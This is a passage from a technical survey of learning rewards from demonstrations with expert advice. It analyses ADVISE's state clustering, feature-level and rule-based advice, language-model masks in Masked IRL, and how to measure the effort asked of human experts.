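One answer suits a whole cluster only if the same actions are best throughout it. Jong and Stone had earlier proposed merging states that share an optimal action, which requires a learned policy to identify those actions. ADVISE has no such policy when it forms the clusters, so it estimates the best actions from the demonstrator's behaviour. It represents each state as a list of how often the demonstrator took each action there, such as 80% right and 20% down. K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, places a chosen number of centres among these lists and assigns each state to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its states, and repeats the assigning and moving until the groups stop changing.

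The method relies on Odom and Natarajan's assumption that demonstrators make the same mistakes in similar states. If so, the stop signs that a driver rolls through should end up in the same cluster, and one answer could correct the mistake at all of them.

But other states may end up in that cluster too. Suppose the driver keeps going 95% of the time on an open road and 90% of the time at stop signs, and brakes 95% of the time behind stationary cars. With two clusters, k-means groups the stop signs with the open road. If most of the cluster is open road, "drive on" is the best single answer for it, and that answer confirms the mistake at stop signs that the advice should have corrected. More clusters might separate the two, but their frequencies differ by only five percentage points. With 20 visits to each state, braking one more or one fewer time changes a frequency by that much.

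ADVISE gives every state that the demonstrations never visit the same artificial frequencies, 25% for each of four actions, so these states fall into one cluster. A car skidding left and a car skidding right would be in the same cluster, although they need opposite steering.

In a very large task, most states have at most one visit. With four actions, those states have only five possible lists of frequencies, one for each action and one for unvisited states. K-means can't find more than five distinct groups among them, however many clusters the user asks for. The expert would, for example, have to give one answer for what the car should do in all the states where the demonstrator turned left.

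Odom and Natarajan note that a learner could easily add information about the states themselves, which could help a great deal in finding similar ones. They left it out because not every task provides it, and clustered states identified only by number. Their yellow-light question would need this information, because a learner that has only state numbers can't identify which states have a yellow light. Without it, a learner in a grid could still highlight the squares on a map, but in other tasks the expert might have to work out what states 12, 87 and 203 have in common before answering.

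### Scoring the clusters

ADVISE combines two kinds of uncertainty about a state $s$:

$$U(s) = w\,F(s) + (1-w)\,G(s).$$

$F(s)$ is the entropy of the demonstrator's actions in state $s$. $G(s)$ is the entropy of the learner's policy, assuming it chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$ under the reward it has learned so far. The weight $w$ lies between 0 and 1.

ADVISE can also calculate $F$ for unvisited states by using Laplace smoothing, which adds one imaginary observation of every action. If there are four actions and the demonstrator went right eight times and down twice, the smoothed counts are 9, 3, 1 and 1, and the probabilities are these numbers divided by 14. The entropy is 0.991 with natural logarithms.

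| Demonstrations in the state | $F(s)$ with four actions |
|---|---|
| None | 1.386 |
| 10 visits, actions split 8 to 2 | 0.991 |
| 10 visits, always the same action | 0.755 |
| 100 visits, always the same action | 0.162 |

The last two values are the same whether the repeated action is right or wrong. A demonstrator who always makes the same mistake therefore produces a low $F$, and recording more of the mistake lowers it further. This is a drawback for a method aimed at systematic errors, because $F$ makes the learner less likely to query the states where they occur. Only $G$ can lead it to query such a state.

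Whether $G$ does so depends on the rest of the demonstrations. In an example from Odom and Natarajan, the demonstrator crosses a grid towards a goal but makes mistakes on three squares in the bottom row. A high reward at the goal explains the demonstrations on most of the other squares. It also favours moving right along the bottom row, while the demonstrations on those three squares favour other moves. The program may learn a reward that makes the actions there almost equally good, so $G$ is near 1.386. With $w = 0.5$ and $F = 0.755$, the total is about 1.07, higher than for most states with clear demonstrations.

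The driver who rolls through stop signs is harder to catch because a reward that gives more weight to speed than to stopping explains the behaviour both at stop signs and on the open road, so nothing in the demonstrations contradicts it. If the learned policy is confident enough for $G$ to be 0.12, the total is 0.44. A state with the 8-to-2 split and the same $G$ scores 0.56, so the learner would ask about that state first. ADVISE is therefore likely to miss mistakes that fit a consistent but wrong reward, though it can find those that conflict with the rest of the behaviour.

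$G$ also depends on the scale of the rewards, even though that scale doesn't change the best policy. If one of four actions has a Q-value one unit above the other three, $G$ is 1.27. Multiplying every reward by five widens the gap to five units, and $G$ drops to 0.12. The cap on rewards in the linear program therefore affects which states seem uncertain. Odom and Natarajan do not report the cap or the weight $w$ they used.

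In 2015, Odom and Natarajan published a two-page paper on a version of the method that used the same score but asked the expert about individual states. They tested it on the grid with pits, where the demonstrator acted at random in two key squares. The table shows how often the learned policy reached the goal.

| Pieces of advice | States chosen by uncertainty | States chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
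| 1 | 0% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 6.1% | 9.7% |
| 10 | 33.3% | 9.9% |

Demonstrations alone gave 0.8%. The uncertainty score did worse than random choice until the expert had given ten pieces of advice, which is 40% of the squares in a 25-square grid. The small differences in the first two rows may be chance, since random choice did worse with three pieces than with one. The slow start may also have occurred because unvisited states have the highest possible $F$, which could have led the learner to ask first about squares that hardly mattered.

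The 2016 paper is ambiguous about how to score a cluster's uncertainty. It defines the uncertainty as the average over the cluster's states, but its algorithm adds up the states' scores. This can change which cluster comes first. If one cluster has eight states that score 0.5 each and another has three that score 1.2 each, the smaller cluster comes first by average (1.2 against 0.5) but second by sum (3.6 against 4.0).

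The sum fits Odom and Natarajan's aim of reducing the total uncertainty over all states, provided one answer suits the whole cluster. But it favours large clusters, which are more likely to contain states that need different answers. If a task has 10,000 states and the demonstrations visit 1,000 of them, the first question under the sum will almost certainly be about the cluster of 9,000 unvisited states. The average would also rank that cluster highly, because its states have the highest possible $F$. The paper does not say which version produced the results.

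The printed algorithm also has no rule against asking about the same cluster twice. Advice changes $G$ but not $F$. Suppose an answer about some unvisited states lowers their $G$ from 1.386 to 0.12. With $w = 0.5$, their score is still 0.75, higher than the 0.56 and 0.44 of the visited states above, so the learner could ask the same question again. Odom and Natarajan describe the learner as working through the clusters in order, which suggests they intended one question for each, but an implementation would need an explicit rule to ensure this.

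### What the experiments show

Odom and Natarajan tested ADVISE on three simulated tasks similar to those in the 2013 work, the grid with pits, sailing and traffic signals. The demonstrator made systematic mistakes in certain states and also took a random action about 10% of the time. They compared ADVISE with three other learners:

- one that used only the demonstrations;
- one that asked about single states;
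- one that received advice on randomly chosen states.

Averaged over 100 trials, ADVISE did best in all three tasks, and it improved faster with each question than the learner that asked about single states. One would expect this if the clusters are good, since each answer covers more states.

To check the clusters, Odom and Natarajan found each cluster's most common best action and measured what share of states had it.

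| Task | States | Actions | Cluster quality | Lowest possible quality | States that don't fit their cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with pits | 25 | 4 | 94.2% | 25% | 1 or 2 |
| Sailing | 50 | 3 | 91.3% | 33.3% | about 4 |
| Traffic signals | 256 | 16 | 69.6% | 6.3% | about 78 |

All three figures are well above the lowest possible values, but those values are easy to beat because they apply only if every action is best equally often within each cluster. If moving right is best on 60% of the squares in a grid, a single cluster containing the whole grid already scores 60%. Giving every state its own cluster scores 100% but saves the expert no work. Knowing the number of clusters would help readers interpret the percentages, but the paper does not report it.

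An average also doesn't show which states ended up in the wrong cluster. In the pit grid, only one or two squares did, but if those were the squares where the demonstrator made mistakes, the advice would have missed the states where it was needed. The improvement in performance suggests that this rarely happened.

Performance fell when states were deliberately misplaced, so good clustering matters. Odom and Natarajan started that test from ideal clusters and ran it only on the pit grid and the sailing task, leaving out the traffic task even though its automatic clusters were the worst. ADVISE still did well on the traffic task with about 78 of the 256 states in the wrong cluster, perhaps because a wrong signal setting may only make some cars wait longer, whereas a wrong step in the pit grid can end the game.

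The three comparisons don't show how much the cluster score contributes beyond the use of larger groups, because no learner in the study asked about randomly chosen clusters. Odom and Natarajan also write in their introduction that the results clearly show the robustness of ADVISE compared with obtaining all the advice in advance. The experiments can't support that claim, because none of the comparison learners received advice that an expert had chosen in advance. An expert who wrote five general rules before learning began might have done as well.

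A more realistic test involved flying a small drone around a room. The drone moved in four directions at a constant height and had to pass three waypoints in order, then return to its starting position before the battery ran out. The controls were imprecise and the demonstrations were noisy 40% of the time. Demonstrations alone did not produce a reasonable policy, and ADVISE guided the drone more reliably. Because ADVISE was compared only with demonstrations, the test shows that advice helped but not whether clustering or careful selection contributed.

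Odom and Natarajan call the drone test a proof of concept, yet they also conclude from it that ADVISE is effective in large, realistic domains. That goes well beyond their evidence. None of the benchmark tasks had more than 256 states, and the simulated expert was always correct about the best actions. The drone flew in the real world, but its task was simple. The results show that clustering can reduce the number of questions the expert is asked in small tasks where somebody can list all the states.

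### How large a cluster should be

A larger cluster lets one answer cover more states but makes it less likely that the answer is right for all of them. Odom and Natarajan describe this trade-off and suggest choosing the cluster size according to the expert's availability, with larger clusters for an expert who has little time. If an expert can answer only ten questions about the 256 traffic states, the clusters must average about 26 states each to cover them all.

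A simple calculation shows when broad questions are worthwhile. Suppose correct advice in a state gains one unit of performance and wrong advice loses $c$ units. If a share $q$ of the $m$ states in a cluster fit the answer, the total effect is

$$m\,\big(q - c\,(1-q)\big).$$

This is positive as long as $c$ is below $q/(1-q)$. With the cluster quality of the pit grid, an answer helps on balance unless wrong advice does at least 16 times as much harm as correct advice does good. In the traffic task, the limit is only 2.3 times. The cluster size $m$ multiplies the benefit or the harm, so a large, mixed cluster can do more damage than a small one.

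Odom and Natarajan's simulated expert handled mixed clusters by preferring the actions that were best in the most states. They note that human experts may instead focus on the more important states. If nine squares in a cluster are safe whichever action the agent takes and the tenth is next to a pit, an expert would do better to give the advice that suits the tenth.

Research on state abstraction, which replaces many states with a few groups, treats the same trade-off more formally. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2017) shows that groups of merely similar states can still lead to behaviour with a bounded loss, and that the user can adjust how similar the states must be. Abel, Arumugam and colleagues (2019), in *State Abstraction as Compression in Apprenticeship Learning*, ask how many groups a learner needs to make decisions much like an expert's. They balance the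 number of groups against the value lost:

$$J(\phi) = |S_\phi| + \beta\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[V^{\pi^E}(s) - V^{\pi_\phi}(\phi(s))\big].$$

Here $\phi$ assigns each state to a group, $|S_\phi|$ is the number of groups, and $\pi_\phi$ is a policy that acts the same way throughout a group. This $\beta$ is a weight, unrelated to the expert's reliability. If the expert gives one answer per group, $\beta$ determines how much value an extra question must recover to be worth asking. With $\beta = 4$, splitting a group in two is worthwhile if it recovers more than 0.25 units of value.

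Abel and colleagues know of no efficient way to minimise this expression, so their algorithm uses a related upper bound. They tested it on an 11-by-11 grid divided into four rooms. With $\beta = 0$, where only the number of groups counts, the algorithm merged the whole grid into one group on average. Raising $\beta$ shifted the balance towards better performance.

ADVISE could set the number of clusters this way, but the method would need changes. The average in the formula weights states by how often the expert visits them, so an algorithm can put a rarely visited state into almost any group with little effect on the average. ADVISE would have to give more weight to the dangerous states that a good expert avoids. Abel and colleagues also object to the simplest grouping, one group for each optimal action, partly because it makes learning harder. That objection matters less for ADVISE, which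 uses the clusters only for queries and still learns a separate reward for every state.

### Reusing advice in similar states

Later work on continuous tasks also reused answers in similar states, but mostly outside IRL. In interactive reinforcement learning, the agent receives the true reward from its environment, and a trainer suggests actions to speed up learning. *A Broad-persistent Advising Approach for Deep Interactive Reinforcement Learning in Robotic Environments* (Nguyen, Cruz and Dazeley, 2021) clusters states by their measurements, such as the position and speed of a cart and of the pole balanced on it. The agent stores the suggested action for the cluster and may reuse it in any state in that cluster.

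This avoids the main weakness of ADVISE's clusters, because two states can count as similar even if no demonstrator has visited either. But similar measurements don't guarantee that the same action is best. Near the distance where a driver should start braking, for example, a few metres can change the best action while hardly changing the measurements. Nguyen and colleagues choose the number of clusters with the elbow method, which stops adding clusters when another one would barely improve the fit to the measurements, so states that need different advice can end up in the same cluster.

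*Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding* (Liang and Cruz, 2026) compares ways of recognising similar states. The table shows how often, on average, the agent reused stored advice during training. The ant is a simulated four-legged robot whose state consists of 105 measurements.

| Task | Clusters | Reused in identical states | Reused within clusters | Reused with a neural network |
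|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart, two actions | 3 | 18 | 6,032 | 28,025 |
| Pole on a cart, continuous force | 4 | 1 | 5,892 | 16,553 |
| Ant | 2 | 0 | 141,952 | 119,721 |
| Ant with two velocities hidden | 4 | 0 | 73,990 | 63,288 |

The column for identical states shows that per-state advice achieves little in a continuous task, because the ant never returned to exactly the same state and so never reused any advice. Clustering states solves that problem, but with only two clusters, one stored action may have to serve a very wide range of positions and movements. Liang and Cruz consider such clusters too coarse.

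The alternative is a neural network that summarises the last 16 states as a list of numbers. The agent takes the five best matches among stored summaries that closely resemble the current one, and combines their actions if they agree well enough. There are no fixed groups, so a similarity threshold controls how widely the agent reuses each piece of advice. In the ant task, a lower threshold led to more reuse and faster early learning, but the agent kept using unsuitable advice later and failed to settle on a good policy.

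The number of reuses is therefore a poor measure of success. In the ant task, clusters produced more reuses than the neural network, but the agent with the network learned faster early on. Liang and Cruz acknowledge that some of this advantage may come from training the network on the actions of a teacher that had already mastered the task. In IRL, the network would have to learn from the demonstrations instead and could inherit the demonstrator's systematic mistakes, much as ADVISE's clusters do.

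Interactive reinforcement learning also tolerates bad groups better than IRL does. Liang and Cruz's agent starts by following stored advice 80% of the time when it finds a match, and gradually relies more on what it has learned from the true reward. An IRL learner has no true reward to check its groups against. Even with a true reward, *Broad-persistent Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning Scenarios* (2022) reports, the accuracy of the grouping greatly affects how fast the agent learns and whether it settles on a policy. Nguyen and colleagues used simulated advisers, as did Liang and Cruz, whose adviser offered advice on half of all steps, far more than a person could keep up.

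ADVISE's successors addressed other kinds of tasks. In *Preference-Guided Planning* (Das, Odom and colleagues, 2018), a planning system asks the expert for preferences, and *Planning with actively eliciting preferences* describes the same approach for planners that break a task into smaller ones. In *Learning through Advice-Seeking via Transfer*, the expert refines a suggestion from the machine instead of starting from nothing. The relational version by Odom and Natarajan changes the groups, describing each one by a logical condition that the expert can read. An expert who finds the condition too broad can decline to answer, whereas ADVISE expects an answer for every cluster, however mixed its states are.

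## Asking about features instead of states

In a continuous task, advice about one exact state may never apply again. Advice about a feature, such as "Keep your distance from the car ahead", avoids this problem because the learner can measure that distance in every state, including states that no demonstration visits.

### What one statement rules out

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of three features, namely speed, closeness to the car ahead and harshness of braking:

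$$r(s) = w_1\,\phi_1(s) + w_2\,\phi_2(s) + w_3\,\phi_3(s).$$

Suppose also that the learner starts with a symmetric prior, under which all directions of the weight vector are equally likely. If the expert says that being close to the car ahead is bad, then $w_2 < 0$. Reversing the sign of $w_2$ in any weight vector gives an equally likely one, so this statement rules out exactly half of the possibilities. Knowing the signs of the other two weights as well leaves one eighth.

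Advice about a single state can also rule out half of all possible directions for the reward weights, if the learner knows what follows from each action. "Brake rather than drive on here" means that the features following from braking have a higher weighted total than those following from driving on. With a linear reward, then, even advice about one state has consequences for others.

Feature statements can rule out more weight vectors than state comparisons once the expert gives a second answer. Two snapshots of the same motorway may give the learner nearly the same comparison. If the two comparisons differ in direction by only 10 degrees, the two answers together still leave 47% of the weight vectors, whereas sign statements about two different features leave 25%.

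The signs of the weights don't determine how to trade one feature against another. The weights $(0.7, -0.1, -0.1)$ and $(0.1, -0.7, -0.1)$ have the same signs, but a car with the first set would tailgate and a car with the second would hang back. The learner still needs demonstrations or comparisons to find the sizes of the weights. A sign also can't express that more of a feature is good only up to a point, as with speed and the speed limit.

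An expert can also say that a feature doesn't matter at all. This fixes the feature's weight at zero, so the learner has one fewer weight to find. It is a stronger statement than giving the weight's sign, and a mistake does more harm because the learned behaviour then ignores the feature completely.

### Teaching a feature the learner lacks

*Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) combined comparisons between behaviours with questions about which features matter, for users who can't demonstrate what they want. As in active IRL, the learner updates its probabilities after each answer, in this case the probabilities of different weight vectors. For example, suppose three features are equally likely to be the most important, and people name the right one 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. One answer then raises the probability that the named feature is the most important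 from 33% to 80%.

Asking an expert about features works only for features the learner already has. If a driving reward includes speed but nothing about schools, a driver who slows down near schools seems to dislike speed in general. A car trained on that reward then drives slowly everywhere, or too fast past schools, depending on how many of the recordings were made near schools.

In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) let a person teach a missing feature separately from the task. The person gives feature traces, which are movements from states where the feature is strong to states where it is weak. To teach closeness to a laptop, the person starts with the robot's hand above the laptop and guides it outwards. In the protocol from *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the work, the person teaches the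 tilt of a cup by starting with the cup upside down and turning it upright.

A feature trace fits the broad definition of advice as teaching without executing the task, and it yields many comparisons at once. The feature should be stronger in each state than in every later one, so a trace of 21 states gives 210 ordered pairs. A neural network $\phi$ learns from each pair through

$$P\big(\phi(s) > \phi(s')\big) = \frac{e^{\phi(s)}}{e^{\phi(s)} + e^{\phi(s')}}.$$

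A second part of the training loss encourages all traces to start at the same high value and end at the same low one. Ten traces of 21 states provide 2,100 ordered pairs and 90 pairs that should have equal values. The person still has to vary the situation, as in the 2020 protocol, where the laptop is moved between traces. Otherwise the network could learn the distance to one spot on the table, and the robot would keep avoiding that spot after the laptop had moved.

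The robot can also detect that a feature is missing. When a person pushes the arm during a task, the robot compares the push with the smallest one that would have changed its known features by the same amount. Suppose its only feature is the height of the cup, and the person pushes hard sideways, away from the laptop. The height barely changes, so a tiny push would have had the same effect on it. Because the actual push was much larger, it suggests that the person cares about something else, and the robot asks for traces. It adds the new feature with a weight of zero, then reuses the original push to adjust that weight.

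Bobu and colleagues tested the traces with non-experts, in a study run online with a simulated arm because of the pandemic. The participants found the method intuitive and taught useful features. When the researchers built whole rewards from features that novices had taught, the advantage over learning directly from raw states was less clear.

### Rules about objects

A rule such as "if a faster car comes up on your right, move right" applies no matter how many cars are on the road. In *Knowledge-Based Probabilistic Logic Learning*, Odom, Khot and colleagues let experts write such advice as logical statements, which the learner takes into account at every update.

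Odom and Natarajan extended this work in *Human-Guided Learning for Probabilistic Logic Models* (2018). A rule there has a condition, a preferred action and an avoided action. The learner imitates the demonstrator directly instead of inferring a reward, and the authors mention IRL as a possible extension. In every round of training, it adjusts the score of each action in each example by

$$\Delta = \alpha\,(I - P) + (1-\alpha)\,(n_t - n_f).$$

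$I$ is 1 if the demonstrator took the action and 0 otherwise, and $P$ is the probability the model currently gives that action. $n_t$ is the number of rules that label the action as preferred, and $n_f$ is the number that label it as one to avoid. The weight $\alpha$ balances the demonstrations against the advice.

This weight matters a lot when a rule is wrong. Suppose a rule favors an action the demonstrator never takes. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the adjustment reaches zero when the action's probability is about 11%, so the policy still mostly follows the demonstrations. With $\alpha = 0.5$, it reaches zero only at 100%, so with enough training, a single wrong rule overrides any number of demonstrations.

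Rules with exceptions cause a different problem. Odom and Natarajan give an example with a second rule, for when there is a traffic stop on the right: prefer staying in lane or moving left, and avoid moving right. If a fast car also approaches on the right, both rules apply. Counting each rule once gives:

| Action | Rule about the fast car | Rule about the traffic stop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
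| Move right | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Stay in lane | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Move left | 0 | +1 | +1 |

An adviser who meant the traffic stop as an exception would want to rule out moving right. But the rules only cancel each other out, so if the demonstrator usually moves right for faster cars, the learned driver may still move right, towards the stop. The adviser can prevent this by adding "unless there is a traffic stop on the right" to the rule about the fast car. The method also accepts conditions written as a decision tree, which suits rules with several exceptions.

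In the driving test, the learner had 10,000 examples from a driver who made systematic mistakes, such as always keeping to the left lane. The advice was to stay in the current lane unless there were cars ahead. This advice significantly improved the learner's predictions of a good driver's actions in another 10,000 examples. As in the 2013 method, the researchers gave all the advice before learning began.

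*Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (Golivand, Shindo and colleagues, 2025) lets the learner choose what to ask about. The agent has access to the true reward, so this is ordinary, not inverse, reinforcement learning. It asks about the most uncertain state it has visited, and the expert names the best action and, optionally, the conditions that justify it. In the submarine game Seaquest, one such state is described by eight facts about divers, directions and oxygen. The expert answers "go up" and marks only the low oxygen as relevant, so the advice applies in every state with low oxygen.

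With five pieces of advice in a simplified Seaquest, the average score was 110 when the expert marked the conditions and 40 when the expert gave only actions. In the platform game Kangaroo, with three pieces, the average was 55 with marked conditions and 51 with only actions. Golivand and colleagues also checked how many reference rules the learned policies followed. In Seaquest, the share rose from 44% to 75% when the expert marked the conditions. GPT-5 wrote the reference rules, so this measures agreement with a language model's account of good play. Golivand and colleagues report no study with participants.

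A rule can also fail by being too general. In Kangaroo, the player has to climb ladders to reach the top. Before learning began, the researchers tried the rule "whenever you are on a ladder, go up" by raising the Q-value of going up. The agent got stuck in a loop, climbing down ladders so that it could climb them again. An IRL learner that translated the same rule into a reward for climbing could get stuck in the same way. Measured by the reference rules, though, the damage was smaller than this suggests. With the ladder rule alone, the policy still followed all three reference rules, and it stopped following one only when the researchers also added extra rewards to guide the agent.

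### Letting a language model mark what matters

Logical rules require someone to define a vocabulary and write in it. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) starts from instructions in ordinary language and uses language models to work out which parts of the state the instructions concern.

A robot arm carries a mug across a table with a laptop on it and a person nearby. Nineteen numbers describe each state: 12 for the position and rotation of the robot's hand, three each for the positions of the person and the laptop, and one for the height of the table. If a demonstration passes far from the laptop, the demonstrator might want to protect the laptop, stay near the person, or move in curves. The instruction "stay away from the laptop" makes the first explanation much more likely.

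The method has three steps:

1. If the instruction is ambiguous, GPT-5 compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points. "Stay away", together with a path that bends around the laptop, becomes "stay away from the laptop".
2. GPT-4o receives the clear instruction and a description of the state, and marks each of the 19 numbers with 1 (relevant) or 0 (irrelevant). These marks form the mask $m$.
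3. A neural network learns the reward from the demonstrations and instructions, with a penalty for reacting to irrelevant numbers.

The penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{s}\sum_{j=1}^{19} (1-m_j)\,\big|\,r(s^{(j)} \mid \ell) - r(s \mid \ell)\,\big|\Big],$$

where $\ell$ is the instruction and $s^{(j)}$ is the state $s$ with random noise added to its $j$-th number. The full training loss is the usual IRL loss plus $\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}}$. Suppose shifting the person's position changes the reward by 0.4, although the instruction concerns only the laptop. With $\lambda = 10$, the weight used in simulation, that one change adds 4 to the loss. The same change in response to the laptop's position adds nothing.

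A simpler option, explicit masking, zeroes every input that the language model labels irrelevant. If a label is wrong, the network can't recover that input. With the penalty, the network can still use the input if doing so explains the demonstrations well enough to outweigh the penalty.

In simulation, Hwang and colleagues built preferences from five features: the distances to the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face, and the orientation of the mug. Each feature could be good, bad or irrelevant, which gives $3^5 - 1 = 242$ preferences. They trained on 40 preferences and fine-tuned on 30 others, then measured how often the learned reward was higher for the better of two movements.

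Masked IRL performed as well as, or up to 15% better than, a learner that received the same instructions but no masks. It generalised well from as few as five demonstrations per preference. For comparable performance, explicit masking needed up to 33% more demonstrations, and the learner without masks needed up to 4.7 times as many, or about 24 instead of five. Because the instructions were the same, this last saving came from the masks rather than extra advice.

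Two experts guided a real robot arm by hand through 1,200 demonstrations of 50 preferences. For preferences outside the training set, Masked IRL had 44.8% lower regret than the learner without masks, and 59.4% lower regret when given perfect masks. Errors in the language model's masks therefore raised regret by about 36% compared with perfect masks. The study did not include lay users, whose instructions may be harder to interpret.

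### When the instruction is ambiguous

Hwang and colleagues tested ambiguous instructions with six simple preferences, which were to stay close to or far from the table, the laptop or the person. They cut each instruction down to only the relation ("stay close") or only the object ("table"). GPT-5's suggestions included the right meaning 76.4% of the time. When GPT-5 guesses the wrong object, the robot might carry the mug high above the table and straight over the laptop.

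They also compared the masks with the correct ones, using precision and recall. Precision is the share of numbers marked relevant that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant numbers that the mask includes.

| Instruction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 0.531 | 0.910 |
| Clarified by GPT-5 | 0.705 | 0.882 |
| Clear from the start | 0.789 | 1.000 |

Low precision leaves irrelevant numbers in the reward, so the robot may learn to stay near a person who happened to stand close by during the demonstrations. Low recall leaves out something the expert cares about, so the robot may move directly over the laptop. Hwang and colleagues write that clarification improved all the measures, but recall fell from 0.910 to 0.882. Although that drop is small enough to be chance, the table shows a benefit only for precision, where errors are less dangerous.

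Recall was perfect for clear instructions, but that test covered only the six simplest preferences. In the larger test, explicit masking did well with perfect masks but poorly with the language model's masks, which suggests that the language model discarded relevant numbers when instructions covered several features.

On new preferences, Masked IRL with clarified instructions had a 21.4% higher win rate than the learner without masks and with ambiguous instructions. This comparison changes both the masks and the wording. The researchers also trained on the most accurate of five rounds of clarification, which a user could not identify without already knowing the right answers. The clarification step needs a demonstration, so it cannot resolve the ambiguity when a new user only says "stay away".

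### Language models that answer for the expert

Masked IRL uses language models to interpret what an expert has said, but language models can also do part of the expert's job. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses one to write the reward as program code from expert demonstrations. An evolutionary search generates and improves the candidate programs. The method learned accurate rewards in simulated movement, grid-world and smartphone tasks. Because people can read the code, an expert could object to a particular line, such as a penalty that starts too close to the laptop, without having to come up with the rule themselves.

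Language models can also help to decide what to ask. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, look for features that the demonstrator may have neglected. People who attend to a feature tend to keep it steady, so a feature that varies widely across demonstrations is suspicious. But it may also vary because the person doesn't care about it. In their model, the probability of a demonstration $\tau$ is

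$$P(\tau \mid \theta, \beta) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\Big),$$

where $\theta_i$ is how much feature $i$ matters and $\beta_i$ is how much attention the demonstrator paid to it. As with the single $\beta$ of a Boltzmann-rational expert, demonstrations can't separate the two, so a neglected feature looks the same as one that doesn't matter.

The robot therefore states which feature it is unsure about and requests demonstrations that take that feature into account. Before it does this, GPT-5.2 removes features that a typical person would consider irrelevant, such as the distance to an apple.

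Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. When the robot named the neglected feature, their new demonstrations raised the quality of the learned reward by 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the full range of rewards in the test data. Demonstrations given without guidance lowered it by 0.018, and those given after watching the robot's current behaviour lowered it by 0.016. The gain was small and depended on giving more weight to the named feature when learning from the new demonstrations, but the result supports the idea that people teach better when they know what the learner is missing.

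Merker, Walker and Bobu, in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), replace the new demonstrations with comparisons between two movements. The learner keeps what it has learned about well-demonstrated features, starts afresh on neglected ones, and assumes that features the language model labels as irrelevant have weights near zero. In simulation, the learned reward after five comparisons was on average 13.0% better than with a standard method that didn't separate the features. In a study with 12 people and a simulated arm, starting the learner this way and adding a sentence that named the neglected feature each improved the reward, and together they improved it more than their separate effects would suggest.

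However, when there was just one neglected feature and simulated users judged only that feature, the learned reward improved at first and then got worse. The users' answers showed that distance from the person mattered, but not how it compared with distance from the laptop. As the weight on the person grew, the weight on the laptop shrank, so a robot with that reward would avoid the person but take too little care around the laptop. One participant in the human study was also unsure how much priority to give the named feature.

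Wrong guesses about which features the demonstrator neglected did harm in simulation too. If the learner misclassified a well-demonstrated feature as neglected, it discarded what it had learned about that feature, so its reward was worse at first, until enough comparisons replaced the lost information.

Neither human study tested such mistakes, because the researchers always supplied the correct neglected feature. A mistake about relevance could be harder to notice. A language model can predict what people usually care about, but it lacks the information that the bowl on this table is an heirloom. If it filters out the distance to the bowl, the robot will never ask about that feature and may carry a hot drink over the bowl.

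## Measuring what choosing and answering cost the expert

Most of the methods above are designed to ask few questions, and their experiments use the number of queries to measure the burden on the expert. This count doesn't reflect differences in how much effort each question takes or how reliable the answer is. Asking whether to brake and asking for a ten-step demonstration both count as one query, and advice that an expert writes unprompted isn't counted.

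The expert's burden has five parts, and a count of queries captures only the first:

- the number of questions;
- the time each question takes, including the time to read or watch it;
- the mental effort of answering;
- the errors in the answers;
- the effort of deciding what to say when the learner doesn't ask.

Errors belong on the list because the learner has to ask more questions to make up for them. Suppose a learner asks yes-or-no questions and considers both answers equally likely. An expert who is right 90% of the time provides 0.53 bits per answer, and one who is right 70% of the time provides 0.12. The second expert has to answer about 45 questions to give the learner as much information as the first gives in ten.

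Cui, Koppol and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Relationship between Interactions and Outcomes in Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning*, note that researchers have mostly measured the burden of teaching by duration, people's ratings of mental load, or both. Duration captures only part of the burden, and ratings vary widely between people. The survey found no study that traced how differences in effort between kinds of input affect what the learner finally learns.

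### How long an answer takes

In *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2012) had 18 people teach a humanoid robot to pour cereal, add salt and pour a drink. After two demonstrations of each skill, the robot asked two scripted questions. The table shows the average times in seconds.

| What the robot asked for | Example | Asking | Answering | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
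| A verdict on a movement | "Can I pour cereal like this?" | 14.1 | 3.3 | 17.4 |
| A new demonstration | "Can you show me how to add salt from here?" | 7.4 | 24.1 | 31.4 |
| Information about a feature | "Can I pour at different heights?" | 9.6 | 7.2 | 16.7 |

Giving a demonstration took seven times as long as giving a verdict, but only 1.8 times as long when including the time spent watching the robot ask. A few participants had trouble understanding the feature questions. Excluding those participants, the average answer took 4.1 seconds. Each kind of question was paired with only one skill, so part of the difference in time may come from the skills.

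Ten of the 18 participants found the verdicts easiest to give, but the differences in ease were small enough to be due to chance. Quick answers also left out information. Nearly everyone replied to the verdict questions with a plain yes or no, and one participant wrote afterwards that their "yes" applied only to a full box of cereal, a condition the robot never received.

Demonstrations can be faster to give than comparisons. In *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans* (2021), Koppol, Admoni and Simmons had people land a simulated spacecraft with a keyboard, and comparing two videos of landings took significantly longer than flying one landing. Merker and colleagues describe comparisons as low-effort input, which is plausible when the alternative is guiding a robot arm but doesn't hold for every task.

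Practice takes time too. In *How to Train Your Robots?* (2025), 12 students practised until they felt ready to demonstrate a task. They needed less practice when they moved the robot's arm by hand than when they controlled it remotely. They preferred moving the arm by hand for controlling the robot but remote control for collecting data on a large scale, so the best method may depend on how many demonstrations are needed.

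### Mental effort

The spacecraft task was one half of a larger online study with 144 participants. The other half worked on captions for photographs. Everyone tried four kinds of input, answering five questions with each. In the spacecraft task these were:

- flying a landing;
- giving a recorded landing a thumbs up or down;
- choosing the better of two landings;
- marking the best part of a landing with a slider.

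Participants rated their mental effort on a nine-point scale. They also had to press a key whenever a coloured circle turned pink, on the theory that people react more slowly when their minds are busy.

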